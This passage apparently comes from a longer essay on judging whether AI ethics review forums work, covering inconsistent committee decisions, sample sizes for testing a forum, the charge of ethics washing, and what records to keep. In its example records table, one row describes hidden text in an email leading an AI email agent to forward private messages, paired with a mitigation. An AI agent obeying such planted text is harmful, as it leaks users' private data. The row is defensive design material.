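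The third test was more realistic, because the committees thought they were handling an ordinary application. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and colleagues (2016) proposed a trial that would enrol babies unless their parents objected. Three of the 12 committees refused to accept this, while the other nine eventually approved the trial. This kind of disagreement is about a principle, so better minutes or more training might not remove it. National guidance doesn't always prevent disagreement either. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* found that local committees in Italy and Israel interpreted their national guidance differently when reviewing a European study of the genetics of sepsis, and approved only some of the hospitals that wanted to take part.

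Some variation between panels is useful, because a team learns more from two panels that notice different real risks than from two identical reports. A system in which a project passes or fails depending on who read it is much harder to defend. A forum can measure this variation with little effort by giving an old submission to two halves of its membership separately, once or twice a year, and comparing their decisions and three main concerns. GAO included mock applications among the methods it suggested for IRBs.

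### How many projects a fair test needs

Suppose a forum wants to show that it raises the share of projects with a substantive change from 17%, the ICLR figure, to 30%. This would be a large improvement. The organisers compare projects that had a full review with similar ones that did not, and they accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The standard formula for the number of projects in each group is

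(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.30 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 − 0.17)² ≈ 163

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the improvement.

Comparing two groups would take 326 projects in total. Stanford HAI counted just over 160 proposals in five years, enough for only one group. If Stanford gave half of its future proposals a full review and half a lighter one, it would need about ten years to reach that total. By then the technology, the panel and probably the funding programme would be different.

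Inconsistent reviewing makes the test harder. If the forum raised the important concern in only half of the projects, the average would rise to 23.5% instead of 30%, and each group would need almost 600 projects. An organisation that reviews 40 projects a year should therefore not expect to determine from its own figures whether its forum works. If its share of changed projects rose from 20% to 30% in one year, 12 projects would have changed instead of 8, which could easily be luck.

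Five institutions of Stanford's size could collect 326 projects in about two years if they agreed on what a project is, when to look at it again and what counts as a substantive change. The ICLR categories are a reasonable starting point. Each institution could send only a project's category, the type of risk and the coded result, which would reveal few secrets. Each should compare only its own projects with one another, since a hospital and a chatbot company differ in too many other ways.

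Many forums can't review everything, so somebody must also decide which projects go without a full review. Choosing at random among borderline projects is no less fair than choosing the ones that arrive first, but it would be wrong to choose at random whether to review a system that might seriously hurt people.

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 articles on review by research ethics committees, but the field still had no established criteria for evaluating that review. After GAO's report, the advisory committee SACHRP recommended common definitions, shared tools and research grants to support such evaluation, in advice published by HHS. AI forums are new enough to agree on definitions before each has built its own system.

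### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of AI companies say evidence is lacking because some forums were never meant to change anything. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) describes ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. *Why business adoption of quantum and AI technology must be ethical* (2023) applies the charge to ethics committees. If too many members come from industry, they have an interest in keeping goals vague, and the company appears caring while its managers decide as before.

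*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, gives a less conspiratorial version, in which ethics becomes a matter of published principles and web pages while product plans, release dates and partnerships determine what the company does. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the people who write the principles don't control the timetable.

Some of the evidence comes from insiders, who can see things that outsiders can't. Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" served a strategic effort in Silicon Valley to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI, also published an account of what he saw as ethics washing there. Both accounts concern research programmes and guidelines, so they don't show that review forums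 are a sham. OpenAI's decision to keep developing adult mode against its council's unanimous advice is more relevant.

A company that sets up a forum for the sake of its reputation may still find the members hard to ignore, as Axon did when nine of them resigned. A bad motive also doesn't make the advice bad. Bietti's *From ethics washing to ethics bashing* (2020), which Schuett and colleagues cite, uses "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse it. Abolishing a weak forum would end its members' access to the company's plans without producing a law to replace it.

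But these replies could be used to excuse almost any forum, so a better test is what the company gave up to follow the advice. If management accepted 50 recommendations and all of them concerned wording, training or further study, the company resembles the ICLR authors who rewrote their discussion sections. If some delayed a launch or removed a profitable feature, the charge is much weaker. The charge is stronger when a company cites its forum as a reason it needs no binding rules. Anyone invited to join a forum should ask to see the list of declined advice before accepting.

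### Records to keep

Good records make most of these checks possible. Stanford HAI says its organisers code every proposal and the panellists' comments for subject, risks raised and mitigations proposed, so they know which risks are common. The next step is to record what the teams then did. The table does this with invented entries for the earlier example of an AI agent that reads and answers a user's email.

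| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk raised | The harm, who might suffer it and who raised it | Hidden text in an email could make the agent forward private messages (security engineer) |
| Commitment made | A change that an outsider could check, and who is responsible for it | The agent will ask before it writes to a new recipient (product manager) |
| Check date | When someone will look | Two weeks before release, and three months after |
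| Whether the team kept it | Yes, partly or no, with the evidence and the checker's name | Partly: the phone version does not ask |
| Advice declined | The advice, who declined it and why | Tell recipients that a machine wrote the message. The chief executive declined, because users might find it embarrassing |

The check date should depend on the project, since a software team could release a dozen versions in the 12 months that China's rules allow between routine follow-ups. A check before release is the most valuable, because the forum may still have some influence then. A check after release can show whether the team has quietly removed a safeguard that annoyed its users.

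Someone outside the team should check the product as well as the paperwork. Coleman and Bouësseau suggest sending actors to pose as research participants, to see whether researchers obtain consent as they promised. An AI forum could ask a tester to sign up as an ordinary user and try to trigger the problem.

Checking every commitment may take too long, so a forum could check all the serious ones and a random sample of the rest. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 15 of 20 sampled commitments were kept, the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

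A high rate can also mean that teams promise very little. The forum should therefore classify each commitment as a change in wording, procedures or methods, and report the three separately. Teams must be able to change a commitment when the design changes, because the feature it covers may no longer exist. They should make the change before the check date and give a reason, and the original commitment should stay on the record.

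The record of declined advice needs the same care. If management declined advice because it thought a harm was unlikely, someone should check after a year whether the harm happened. The forum should also log serious incidents in all the organisation's projects, including those that triage cleared, and look up what reviewers said about each one. Although a few such cases can't show how much harm the forum prevented, they can show whether it missed the risk, saw it but accepted a weak promise to address it, or gave advice that management refused, and each problem needs a different fix.
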